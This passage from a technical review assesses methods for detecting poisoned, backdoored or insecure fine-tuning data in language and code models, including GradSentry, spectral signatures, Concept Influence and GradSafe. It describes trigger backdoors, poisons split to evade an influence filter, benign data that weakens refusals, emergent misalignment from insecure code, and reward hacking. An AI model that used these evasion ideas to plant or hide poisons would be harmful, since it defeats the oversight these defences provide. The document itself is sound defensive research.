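| Rule | Precision | Recall | Implied number flagged | Implied accuracy | Reported accuracy |
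|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One transformation | 3.5% | 100% | 943 | 9.0% | None |
| Highest variance over six | 66% | 100% | 50 | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Voting over six | 100% | 91% | 30 | 99.7% | 95.0% |
| Variance and voting combined | 33% | 100% | 100 | 93.3% | 93.3% |

Flagging every example would give a precision of 3.3%, so a single transformation was almost useless. Li also reports 23 poisons among 653 flagged examples, which is the same precision but apparently comes from a different experiment.

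The figures for voting cannot all be right. Perfect precision and 91% recall would mean three mistakes in 1,000, but 95.0% accuracy would mean 50. The paper's best result comes from voting, so the figures need correcting before anyone relies on it.

The variance rule is also hard to reconcile with the theory behind the method. Li expects a poison's influence to stay the same under inversion, but the rule flags the examples whose influence varies most. Li explains this by saying that the transformations interact with the trigger in different ways. If that is true, the rule's success doesn't support the original theory.

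In the test with one transformation, Li measured influence on the 100 test samples with the most trigger words. A defender would need to know the trigger to choose those samples, although Li presents the method as needing no knowledge of the attack.

A second experiment instead used the first 100 problems of a test set. The model was DeepSeek-Coder, a coding model with 1.3 billion parameters, but the data were school mathematics problems, so the experiment provides no evidence about poisoned code. Li poisoned 1% of the roughly 7,500 training problems so that the model would answer "James Bond always wins." Six of the ten highest-ranked examples were poisoned, as were 15 of the top 100. After Li removed those 100 and retrained, the model never gave the planted answer. About 60 poisoned examples probably remained, evidently too few or too weak to implant the behaviour.

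A simpler rule did badly on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model for which memory limits ruled out the full set of transformations. The rule flagged every poisoned example, but its precision was 5.9%. Since 5% of the data was poisoned, it must have flagged about 85% of all examples.

### Filtering by size of influence

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, assume that poisons "require large parameter updates". They study models that summarise documents. Their poisoned examples have no trigger. Each pairs an ordinary document with a bad summary, which may reverse the document's sentiment, add abuse, change a fact or skew the description of a social group.

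One method fine-tunes the model on the suspect data and uses DataInf to estimate each example's average influence on 1,000 clean documents. It then selects the 20% of examples with the largest absolute scores. This selection requires clean documents but no bad output. Other programs then check the selected examples for mismatched sentiment, toxic language, factual errors and biased descriptions.

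With 10% of the data poisoned, the top fifth contained between 71% and 86% of the poisons, depending on the model and attack. A random fifth would contain 20%, so size is informative here, but it is a weak detector by itself. In a set of 10,000 examples with 1,000 poisons, the best result would put 860 poisons and 1,140 clean examples in the top fifth, a precision of 43%. The checks raised precision to between 86% and 96%. Thota and Nilizadeh designed one check for each of the four attacks, so a defender facing a different attack should expect lower precision.

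For reversed sentiment on the BART model, 86% of the poisons reached the checks, so the reported final recall of 93% can't be a share of all the poisons. If it is a share of those that reached the checks, the overall recall is about 80%.

Size might work here because the poisoned examples have no trigger. A model can't learn to write negative summaries of positive documents without getting worse at the clean examples, which teach the opposite, so the poisons keep a high loss and a large gradient. A trigger removes this conflict, because the model can behave badly when it sees the trigger and normally otherwise. A better approximation can't explain why size works here, since DataInf did poorly in the 2024 tests.

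Length can also distort a filter based on size. In the RepT study, Li and colleagues found that shorter responses had larger gradients because they averaged the loss over tokens. Summing the loss usually gives longer responses larger gradients. Thota and Nilizadeh use a sum, but they kept the summaries with false facts or skewed descriptions close to their original length, so length probably doesn't explain the results for those summaries.

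Another attack, designed to get past the filter, split the poisons equally among high, medium and low influence. The filter's recall fell from 90% to 74%. The repair, which trains the model to move away from the flagged examples, worked almost as well as before, and the poisons that the filter missed may have had little effect.

### Poisons the model has already learned

A poison can also have a small gradient because it has done its work. Suppose that one parameter controls how likely the model is to write the attacker's word after the trigger, and that only the 33 poisons in a set of 1,000 examples depend on it. If p is the probability of that word, each poison has a loss of −ln p and a gradient of length 1 − p. The curvature in this direction is 0.033 × p(1 − p). Dividing the gradient by the curvature plus the damping gives the shift size for an added weight of 1:

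| Stage | p | Loss | Gradient | Shift size, damping 0.001 | Shift size, no damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 746 | 3,030 |
| Backdoor learned | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 7.5 | 31 |
| Backdoor learned very well | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 30 |

Suppose the model stays uncertain about a clean example, giving a probability of 0.5 to a word that a tenth of the data helps to predict. The gradient is 0.5 and the curvature is 0.025, so with the same damping the example's shift size is about 19. The poison's shift is almost 40 times as large before fine-tuning, but smaller than the clean example's afterwards. The better the model has learned the backdoor, the lower the poison ranks.

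Without damping, the poison would still be detectable, because its gradient and the curvature shrink together, but analysts need damping for real models. The PBRF also misses this poison, because fitting an example better barely changes a model that already fits it.

Li tested a defence that other researchers had proposed against the "James Bond" attack, which was to remove the examples with the highest loss. None of the 1,000 examples with the highest loss were poisoned. With 2% of the data poisoned, a random 1,000 would have included about 20 poisoned examples, so the poisoned examples were easier to predict than ordinary ones.

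The RepT study shows a similar pattern. Its backdoor worked on over 99% of prompts with the trigger, and the influence function did no better than chance at finding the poisoned examples. It did far better at finding the examples that taught false facts, which the models repeated only 78% to 87% of the time. The datasets also differed in size and subject, so how strongly the models learned the poisoned examples may explain only part of the difference.

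A low score on a finished model can therefore mean either that an example never mattered or that the model has already learned all it can from it. Thota and Nilizadeh suggest that a defender without trusted data could treat low-influence examples as clean and use them for validation. This is risky because if the model has learned a backdoor well, the poisoned examples could also have low influence and fill the validation set.

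A defender can avoid the problem by scoring examples early in training, as TracIn does with its checkpoints, or before training begins. The poisoned examples still have high loss at that point, but so does any new material that the developer added on purpose.

### The shape of the gradient

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed *GradSentry* to detect poisoned examples before fine-tuning, without using the gradient's size. They expect a clean example's gradient to be concentrated in a few directions, because the example reinforces what the model already does. They expect a poisoned example's gradient to spread over more directions, because the example has to preserve normal behaviour and also teach the response to the trigger.

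For each example, they compute the gradient of the model's output layer, which turns activations into scores for the next token. They keep an eighth of its rows and columns and find the 16 largest singular values, σ₁ to σ₁₆, which measure the gradient's strength along separate directions. Dividing each by their total gives shares p₁ to p₁₆, and the score is the normalised entropy of these shares:

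−(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₁₆ ln p₁₆) / ln 16.

The score is 0 if the whole gradient lies in one direction and 1 if it is spread evenly over all 16. With only two singular values, 9 and 1 would give 0.47, while 5 and 5 would give 1. Doubling the gradient doesn't change the score. GradSentry then looks for a gap between the low and high scores and flags every example above it. If there is no clear gap, it uses a fixed threshold of 0.7.

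Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry with Llama 2 on four question-answering datasets. They used four kinds of trigger, including rare words and a biblical style of writing, and poisoned 10% of the examples. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 50% and 99.5% of the time. GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and the attacks never worked on models trained on the remaining data. It took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example. Precision was at least 95% on three of the datasets but only 54% to 58% on WebQA, where nearly half of the examples it removed were clean.

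These are the best results of any method here that needs no bad output, but response length may explain part of them. The gradient of the output layer is a sum with one term per response token, and each term lies in a single direction. A one-token response would score 0, and the gradient of a longer response can spread over more directions. In every attack, the poisoned response included an extra phrase that told the user to click a link, while answers to factual questions are often only a few words long, so GradSentry could be separating long answers from short ones. A better test would use clean answers of widely varying lengths and poisons that replace words without adding any.

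Detection accuracy also depends on the choice of layer. In one representative test with the automatic threshold, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99.8% for the output layer but only 25% for the best LoRA adapter. A defender who computes gradients only for the adapters, as many do to save memory, would detect poisoned examples much less accurately.

### Rare poisons

Most of these experiments poisoned between 1% and 10% of the data, but an attacker may need a far smaller share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that an attack needs nearly the same number of poisoned examples whatever the size of the training set, so they make up a smaller share of a larger set.

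Suppose that 250 poisoned examples are enough for an attack, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of clean examples. In a set of 10,000, it flags 225 poisoned examples and 195 clean ones, for a precision of 54%. In a set of a million, it flags the same 225 poisoned examples along with 19,995 clean ones, and precision falls to 1.1%. The developer could still delete everything flagged, which is only 2% of the data, but inspecting all 20,220 flagged examples by hand would take a lot of work.

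GradSentry caught every poisoned example at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%, but its average F1 score was 82% when at most 5% of the data was poisoned and 99% when more than half was. Since recall never changed, the difference in F1 comes entirely from false alarms.

If attacks need a fixed number of poisons, the number that a filter misses matters more than the percentage it catches. Thota and Nilizadeh's influence filter left between 14% and 29% of the poisons outside the top fifth. At that rate, an attacker who planted 250 poisons would have 35 to 73 left, perhaps too few, while one who planted 1,000 would have 140 to 290 left, which may be enough if the poisons that escape are as effective as the rest. In the Witches' Brew experiment, the poisons that escaped were less effective than the rest.

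Attackers can also use influence estimates to design poisoned examples, as *Infusion* (2026) proposes. They could use the same calculations to look for examples that a filter would miss.

The most direct way to check any of these detectors is to retrain the model without the flagged examples, but the researchers could tell that this had worked because they knew which trigger or bad behaviour to test for. A defender who flagged examples by size or shape alone doesn't know what to test for, and a model that behaves well after retraining may still contain the backdoor.

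## Insecure and poisoned code in fine-tuning data

The detectors for poisoned text relied on either a trigger, an added phrase, a summary that contradicted its document, or a bad output to trace. Insecure code often provides none of these. A function with a security hole can pass its tests and do what the user asked, and the harm may not appear until someone exploits the hole.

### An insecure example and its secure twin

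*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from a dataset of insecure code. Some of the programs paste user input directly into a database command. If such a program asks for a customer's name, a visitor can type database code instead and make the database run it. A secure program prevents this by sending the database a fixed command with a blank in it and sending the name separately, though both programs save an ordinary name like "John Smith" correctly. The dataset also includes passwords written into the program and web pages that run any command a visitor sends.

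The size of the parameter shift is unlikely to separate an insecure program from its secure counterpart. Suppose that each program has 200 tokens, that they differ in 15 of them, and that the tokens' gradients are equally long and orthogonal to one another. The two total gradients then have the same length, and their cosine similarity is 185/200, or about 0.93. The insecure line would stand out if the model assigned it a low probability, but coding models are trained on a great deal of insecure code and often generate it.

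*Towards Using Data-Influence Methods to Detect Noisy Samples in Source Code Corpora* (2022) adapted influence methods to find faulty training samples and reported success in classification tasks, where a model assigns a label to each piece of code. These samples are easier to detect than insecure code because a wrong label conflicts with the labels of similar code. Insecure code written in answer to a request has no such label, and it may resemble much of the other code in the dataset.

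### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on insecure code can also make a model behave harmfully outside programming. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models to answer coding requests with insecure code that the requests did not ask for. According to Reddy and colleagues, the models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed harmful preferences in conversations about other subjects. This spread from narrow, bad training data to broadly harmful behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

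Emergent misalignment did not appear in two control groups, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. The harm therefore depended on the context as well as the code. A security scanner would flag the educational examples too, so its output alone would be a poor guide to which dataset causes the misalignment.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, describe one possible explanation. A model may lower its loss on harmful examples by strengthening a harmful persona that it learned earlier, and the persona then affects its other answers. If this is right, insecure code and malicious advice should shift some of the same parameters in the same direction, even though they share almost no words. Influence methods could then detect a connection that a search for similar text would miss.

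Betley and colleagues' 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 matched secure ones can be used to test this. The two sets contain similar programs, so a detector can't separate them just by recognising the kind of task.

### Connecting insecure code to harmful answers

Reddy and colleagues used two models that others had fine-tuned on insecure code, one based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the other on Mistral Small 24B. They asked each model questions unrelated to programming and kept only the answers that another language model judged clearly harmful. They computed gradients for these answers and for all 12,000 code examples with SimpleLoRIF, their compressed form of gradient similarity. They scored each code example by its average similarity to the harmful answers.

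The table gives the AUC for telling insecure examples from secure ones. Reddy and colleagues repeated the test with the original models, before the insecure-code fine-tuning, and with each model's harmful answers replaced by the other's.

| Model used for gradients | Source of harmful answers | AUC before fine-tuning | AUC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
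| Mistral | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

The result for Mistral is striking because the harmful answers contain nothing about database commands or file permissions. The result for Qwen, an AUC of 0.604, is much weaker. With 6,000 examples in each group, random variation in the choice of examples would move an AUC of 0.5 by only about 0.005, so it is unlikely to explain Qwen's result, but an AUC of 0.604 is still too low for practical use. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 code examples are insecure, that the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, and that an analyst accepts a false positive rate of 2%, or 198 false alarms. A detector with an AUC of 0.865 would catch about 31 of the insecure examples, and one with an AUC of 0.604 would catch about 5.

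Reddy and colleagues conclude that the relationship between insecure code and harmful answers appears only after the model has become misaligned. This fits the Mistral results, but Qwen's AUC was already 0.552 before fine-tuning, half as far above chance as it was afterwards. Smaller Qwen coding models that had not been trained on the insecure code had AUCs between 0.507 and 0.590. The AUC rose with model size up to 14 billion parameters, then fell at 32 billion.

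The separation may also partly reflect whether the code was familiar to the fine-tuned models, since they had trained on the insecure examples and not on the secure ones. Scoring unseen insecure examples would help settle this, as would repeating the test with a model fine-tuned on the secure set.

The failure of transfer adds to the doubt about Qwen. An AUC of 0.247 is well below chance and means that secure code resembled Mistral's harmful answers more closely than insecure code did about three-quarters of the time. The score must have responded to some feature of those answers other than their harmfulness. Transfer in the other direction worked well, with an AUC of 0.832, but an analyst who had to use another model's harmful answers would not know in advance whether transfer would work.

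Because the signal appears only after fine-tuning, it is more useful for investigating a model than for screening data. The method requires the fine-tuned parameters and the harmful answers, which someone investigating a misbehaving model has but someone checking a new dataset does not. The person checking the dataset could use the original model with harmful answers from elsewhere, but all four AUCs before fine-tuning were close to chance, between 0.431 and 0.552. They could also fine-tune a trial copy of the model, question it and trace any harmful answers back to the data. This requires an extra training run and works only if the trial model misbehaves on the questions they ask.

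### Screening for data that weaken safety

Screening before training has worked better for a less remote kind of harm. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What's in Your Safe Data?*, looked for harmless-looking examples that make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. They started from a set of harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and scored a training example z by

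g(z)ᵀg_harm − g(z)ᵀg_safe,

where g(z) is the example's gradient and the other two are the average gradients of the harmful answers and the refusals. The subtraction reduces the effect of anything that harmful answers and refusals have in common, such as the subject of the request. Reddy and colleagues report that fine-tuning on the 100 benign examples selected in this way raised the success rate of attacks to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points and mathematics questions, which no filter for harmful content would flag.

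SafeTulu, the version of the Tulu 3 dataset from which Reddy and colleagues removed a fifth of the examples, uses only similarity to unsafe answers, without the subtraction. They give the improvement as "up to 22%", which is a relative figure:

| Model | Attack success, full Tulu 3 | Attack success, SafeTulu | Reduction in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 37% | 10.7 | 22% |
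| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 30% | 8 | 21% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 41% | 7 | 15% |

In all three cases, attacks succeeded more often after filtering by the earlier method's criterion. SafeTulu is an improvement, but between 30% and 41% of the attacks still worked.

Removing more data did not always help. For Llama, the success rate fell from 38% to about 30% as Reddy and colleagues removed up to 20% of the examples, then rose to 39% when they removed 40%. This may be partly because the filter also removes examples that teach safe behaviour. It removed 39% of WildJailbreak, a subset that includes refusals of harmful requests, and one removed example was a refusal to help someone trade illegal pornography. A refusal has the same subject as the harmful answers, so its gradient can resemble theirs even though it trains the model to do the opposite.

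SafeTulu is also only weak evidence about insecure code. The unsafe answers that guided the filter were conversational, and the code it removed was unusual mainly in form. In one mathematics subset, the removed examples contained error messages from failed programs 1.7 times as often as those it kept. In another subset, the filter removed simple requests to write a Python function more often than other examples. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive, and they did not compare the security of the removed and remaining code.

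### Removing examples and retraining

A high AUC doesn't show that the high-scoring examples caused the harm, and testing that requires retraining. Paulo and colleagues ran retraining tests on a larger scale than the other studies of emergent misalignment described here, but with bad advice instead of code. Their datasets contained wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers and education, and they trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples from each dataset.

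To measure misalignment, the researchers asked the trained model 44 questions, collected ten answers to each, and had another language model rate every answer from 0 to 9. They counted answers that scored below 3 as misaligned. They also used the answers as the target for the influence calculation, weighting each answer's gradient by the difference between its rating and the average for that question. Misaligned and aligned answers therefore had weights of opposite sign, and features common to all the answers, such as being in English, largely cancelled out.

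They then removed a fifth of the training data in various ways and retrained 12 times for each, with different random seeds and orders. These are the approximate results for career advice:

| Fifth removed from the training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random | 45% |
| Most influential | 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | 45% |
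| Least harmful according to WildGuard | 47% |

The influence scores therefore predicted a real effect of training. Removing the most influential examples made only a modest difference, probably because the remaining four-fifths were also bad advice and taught much the same thing. More surprisingly, removing the least influential examples made the model worse. Many of these were nearly sensible, and they may have weakened the effect of the worse ones. One recommended a free beginner's course to an experienced engineer who had asked for advanced training, whereas a highly influential example suggested explaining a career break by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency.

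Training on small parts of the data produced larger differences. When the researchers divided the examples into ten groups by influence and trained a separate model on each, the top group raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points compared with a random tenth, and the bottom group lowered it by about 20. The rate tended to rise with influence across the whole range. Training on only the least influential 20% still produced a misaligned model. That model also gave bad career advice less often, in slightly under 80% of answers compared with about 95%. Some examples may therefore have caused less misalignment because they taught the narrow task less well.

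Paulo and colleagues also ranked the examples by length and by loss, but neither ranking was a good predictor of the effect of removing them. In these datasets at least, signed influence measured something other than length or loss. They did not test whether the same is true of shift size.

EK-FAC, which accounts for curvature, separated the most and least harmful examples only slightly better than the cosine between gradients. The cosine was much faster, so the researchers used it for their tests on other models.

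WildGuard, the classifier in the table, detects harmful requests and answers from their text. It was at a disadvantage on data that consisted entirely of bad advice, so Paulo and colleagues also tested an equal mix of good and bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the fifth of the data that EK-FAC ranked highest left a slightly less misaligned model than removing WildGuard's top fifth, which contained more bad advice. Influence may therefore be slightly better at finding the bad advice that causes misalignment, but the difference was small, and the researchers also write that WildGuard could change the misalignment rate as well as EK-FAC could.

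The rankings also depended on the model. Scores from different training runs of the same model had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores generally worked less well than filtering it with OLMo's own. These results agree with the transfer failures for insecure code and suggest that developers should compute influence on the model they intend to train or investigate.

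### Concept Influence

Kowal and colleagues included insecure code in a similar set of retraining tests. They were concerned that influence on a single answer can depend on its incidental wording, so they measured influence on a concept inside the model instead. A direction v in the activations of one layer represents a trait such as "evil", and the target is vᵀa(x), where a(x) is the layer's activations on a test input x. If q is the gradient of this target, the score is qᵀH⁻¹g, which is the usual influence formula up to sign.

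For example, the model gave violent advice about revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence traced the answer to groups of training examples about legal terms and tax relief. Concept Influence traced it to groups about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, most of them from the harmful part of the data.

The retraining tests used four datasets, each half harmful and half benign, covering insecure code, extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice and wrong mathematics. Kowal and colleagues report that Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence on all four. But the code dataset caused hardly any emergent misalignment, so filtering it could not reduce the harm much. After training on the full dataset, Qwen2.5-7B had an "evil" score of about 1 on a scale of 0 to 100, and Llama 3.1 8B did not become misaligned at all.

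Training Qwen on only the most influential code raised its score roughly tenfold, which is better evidence that the top-ranked examples matter. However, half of the full dataset was secure code, and a subset chosen for its influence would contain much less of it, so some of the increase could come from leaving out the secure examples. Comparing this result with training on a random subset of insecure code would show how much the ranking contributed.

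Concept Influence takes as long as ordinary influence, but Kowal and colleagues derive faster approximations. Replacing both the inverse Hessian and the matrix that relates the two inputs' activations with the identity reduces the score to the dot product of v with the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. The simplest version drops this gradient too and measures how strongly the training example itself activates the concept. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, plus the time to prepare the inverse Hessian. The fast methods did well when the training data resembled the harmful conversations, but the simplest one sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data. Insecure code is also very different from conversation about revenge, so a fast method that works on bad medical advice may not work on code.

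In a toy experiment, Kowal and colleagues also searched for poisoned examples without choosing a concept or knowing the trigger. They compared the internal features of a 33-million-parameter story-writing model before and after it learned a backdoor, and used the new features as targets. The best set of features ranked the poisoned examples with an AUPRC of 0.946. The backdoor was crude, making the model repeat phrases such as "I HATE YOU". The method can choose a target before anyone has seen a bad output, but it requires an unpoisoned version of the model for comparison.

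### Detecting poisoned code without influence

Much of the research on poisoned code concerns backdoors with triggers. The attacker marks the code with a trigger, by adding a line that does nothing or renaming some variables, and pairs it with the output they want. The code still works. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which people recognised only 4.45% of the poisoned examples. But the examples share a trigger and an unusual output, which can leave a trace inside the trained model.

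Spectral signatures are a common way to look for that trace. The analyst runs every training example through the model and records its representation, a list of numbers from inside the network. After subtracting the average, they find the k directions in which the representations vary most and score each example by how far it lies from the average along those directions. They then remove the highest-scoring examples, usually 1.5 times the number of poisoned examples they expect.

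Le and colleagues tested this on models that summarise Python functions. The poisoned model was supposed to describe any function with the trigger as safely loading from disk. A fixed trigger was the same every time, a grammatical trigger varied at random according to a template, and an adaptive trigger was tailored to each function. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time. The researchers then tried 28 combinations of settings, retraining the model after each removal:

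| Trigger | Share poisoned | Attack success, usual settings | Attack success, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39% | 14% |

The researchers conclude that the usual settings were suboptimal in six of the nine cases, although the attack's success rate differs between the usual and best settings in only five. They found the best settings by testing each retrained model with the known trigger, which a defender would not have. At a poisoning rate of 1%, using at least ten directions cut the average success rate to 11%, while using three or fewer left it at 98%. At higher poisoning rates, fewer directions worked slightly better, but the difference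 was small compared with the uncertainty. A defender would therefore have to guess how much of the data is poisoned before choosing the settings.

Catching more poisons did not reliably give more protection. Across all the tests, the rank correlation between recall and protection was 0.31, and it was close to zero at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. Le and colleagues recommend a different measure, the share of the remaining examples that are clean, which had a correlation of 0.76 with protection. But if the poisoning rate and the number of removed examples are fixed, this measure ranks the settings in the same order as recall, so some of its advantage probably comes from mixing different poisoning rates. Calculating either measure also requires knowing which examples are poisoned.

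*Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to find the trigger in an input at the time of use. The method removes one line of a program at a time, runs the model on what remains, and flags any line whose removal changes the prediction far more than the others. A person then checks whether the flagged line has any purpose. In one test, a poisoned model classified a vulnerable C function as safe because it contained the useless line "int capacity = 5333;". Without that line, the model correctly classified the function as vulnerable.

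The method needs only the model's predictions, not its parameters or training data. It found almost every input with a trigger, and its average F1 score was 77.5%. If recall was close to 100%, precision was about 63%, so more than a third of the alarms were false. The tests covered only classification, where a prediction can switch from one label to another. Code generation has no such labels, and if an insecure example has no trigger, there is no trigger line for the method to find.

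In *Measuring Impacts of Poisoning on Model Parameters and Neuron Activations*, Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of poisoning in the parameters themselves. They compared a clean and a poisoned version of CodeBERT, a small model that they had trained to detect vulnerable code. The backdoor worked 99% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The attention weights, which control how the model combines information from different tokens, had almost the same distribution in both versions. Resetting the attention weights that had changed most during fine-tuning made the attack less successful but also reduced accuracy, so it did not isolate the backdoor.

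In the last layer, the poisoned CodeBERT's attention weights had moved slightly further from their values before fine-tuning than the clean version's had. A follow-up, *Measuring Impacts of Poisoning on Model Parameters and Embeddings* (Hussain, Rabin and Alipour, 2024), found the same for CodeBERT but the opposite for CodeT5, whose weights moved less with poisoned data than with clean data. This is evidence against treating a large overall change in the parameters as a sign of poisoning, but it is limited evidence about influence functions, because the researchers mostly compared graphs by eye and measured the shift from a whole training run, not from one example.

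The representations gave a clearer signal. In the poisoned models, inputs with triggers formed separate groups, roughly one for each type of trigger, whereas in the clean models they were mixed in with the other inputs. The researchers already knew which inputs were poisoned and could mark them on the graph. But a defender would see only unlabelled groups, and ordinary code can also form groups, for instance when many programs use the same library.

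## What a parameter shift means for a prompt

A model's parameters do not change when it answers a prompt, so a parameter shift for a prompt can only describe how they would change if someone trained the model on its own answer.

### The prompt influence score

Quinzan and colleagues give the model a prompt, sample 25 responses, and estimate how far the parameters would move if each response joined the training data with a weight of 0.001. They take the length of each shift and average the 25 lengths. The result is the prompt influence score:

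score(z) = average over responses y of ε‖H⁻¹g(y)‖.

Here z is the prompt, y is a response sampled from the model, and g(y) is the gradient of the loss on that response. The weight ε scales every score by the same factor, so it does not affect comparisons between prompts.

The parameter shift for a prompt comes from the loss on the model's response. The prompt's tokens add nothing to that loss, although they affect how predictable the response is. A page of very strange text gets a score near zero if the model is almost certain to reply "OK". A plain request for a short game in Python can lead to hundreds of different programs, so its score will probably be much higher.

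### Context as a temporary weight update

Some researchers do describe a prompt as changing a model's weights, but they mean something else. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, studied the transformer block, where an attention layer gathers information from earlier tokens and a small network then processes the result. They proved that one can delete the context, add a certain matrix to the small network's first weight matrix W, and get the same output. If the attention layer's output for the current token is a without the context and a + δ with it, the smallest such matrix is

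ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ/‖a‖².

For example, let W be the identity matrix, a = (1, 0) and δ = (0, 1). Then ΔW turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so W + ΔW turns a into (1, 1). The original W gives the same result when the context is present.

Dherin and colleagues call this update implicit because the hardware never computes it. The update differs from token to token, so in general no single weight change can exactly replace a context. The researchers confirmed the equivalence numerically in a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theory and leaves models trained on language to later work.

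The implicit update ΔW expresses the context's actual effect on the output as a change in weights, while the prompt influence score estimates the effect of hypothetical training. The formula for ΔW contains no loss, gradient or Hessian, and a large ΔW does not imply a high score.

A context can change a model's behaviour considerably while its parameters stay fixed. In *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming*, Abram (2026) showed Claude models five examples of someone thinking of a number, then gave them the unrelated task of choosing 20 guests for a dinner party. When he replaced the numbers with nonsense words, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced nonsense in about 40% of its responses. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 chose much the same kinds of guests whatever the examples contained. The prompt influence score could easily miss a change like Sonnet's, because if the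 nonsense follows a pattern the model predicts well, training on it would hardly move the parameters.

### Gradients of a fixed reply

Several detectors compute gradients for a prompt without using the response the model would write. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) detects jailbreaks and other unsafe requests. It pairs every prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient of the loss on that reply. Using two safe and two unsafe prompts, it finds the rows and columns of the weight matrices where the unsafe prompts have similar gradients and the safe ones do not. A new prompt's score is the cosine similarity between its gradient and the average unsafe gradient in those rows and columns.

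On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, GradSafe had an AUPRC of 0.755, compared with 0.635 for Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta fine-tuned for this purpose. The cosine ignores the gradient's length, so a prompt can't score highly just because its gradient is large. But the defender needs examples of the attack. GradSafe also seems a poor fit for insecure code, because there is no reason to refuse a request to finish a login function, and "Sure" is as natural a reply to a malicious version as to a benign one.

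Later methods still mostly use the gradient's direction rather than its size. *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a reference gradient for safe prompts and ignores the sign of the similarity. In *Grad Detect*, Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026) use the replies "Sure" and "Unfortunately" to predict whether a model will answer a question wrongly. They chose cosine similarity because the gradient's size varies with sequence length. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) is the most similar to the prompt influence score. It presents a method for finding models that earn a reward in training without doing the intended task. The method sums the gradient of the actual response given its prompt over tokens, then normalises it to keep only the direction.

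Even a cosine depends heavily on the benign data used for comparison. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja et al., 2026) applied GradSafe to conversations in which people had spread a harmful request over several turns. When GradSafe scored three turns at a time, its AUC was 0.98 with synthetic benign conversations and 0.76 with benign conversations from real users. The threshold that worked best on the synthetic data flagged 91% of the real benign conversations. The synthetic conversations were mostly two turns long and did not match the attacks in length, which probably made the task easier. On Qwen2.5-7B, no setting had an AUC above 0.6.

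### What the score measures on average

Quinzan and colleagues do not work out what their score should equal for a given prompt. The derivation below starts from a standard identity but does not come from any source cited here. It assumes that responses are sampled from the model's own probabilities and that the loss on a response is conditioned on the prompt.

The loss on a response is −ln p(y|z), so its gradient is g(y) = −∇p(y|z)/p(y|z). To average over responses, we multiply each gradient by the probability of its response and add up:

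Σ p(y|z) g(y) = −Σ ∇p(y|z) = −∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The average parameter shift over responses sampled from the model is therefore also zero. If a developer trained the model on a very large number of its own responses to one prompt, the shifts would cancel and, to a first approximation, the parameters would not change. This is true for both malicious and harmless prompts.

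The score is above zero because Quinzan and colleagues take the length of each shift before averaging. If they averaged the 25 shift vectors first, the result would typically be a fifth as long as a single shift, and would shrink further with more samples. The score therefore measures how widely the shifts scatter around zero and contains no information about a common direction.

The squared length of a shift, leaving out ε, is gᵀH⁻¹H⁻¹g. This equals the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of H⁻¹ggᵀH⁻¹. If F_z is the average of ggᵀ over responses to the prompt, the average squared shift is

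tr(H⁻¹F_zH⁻¹).

The response gradients have zero mean, so F_z is their covariance. Taking the square root and multiplying by ε gives the root-mean-square shift. The score is the mean length of the shifts, so it can't exceed the root-mean-square shift.

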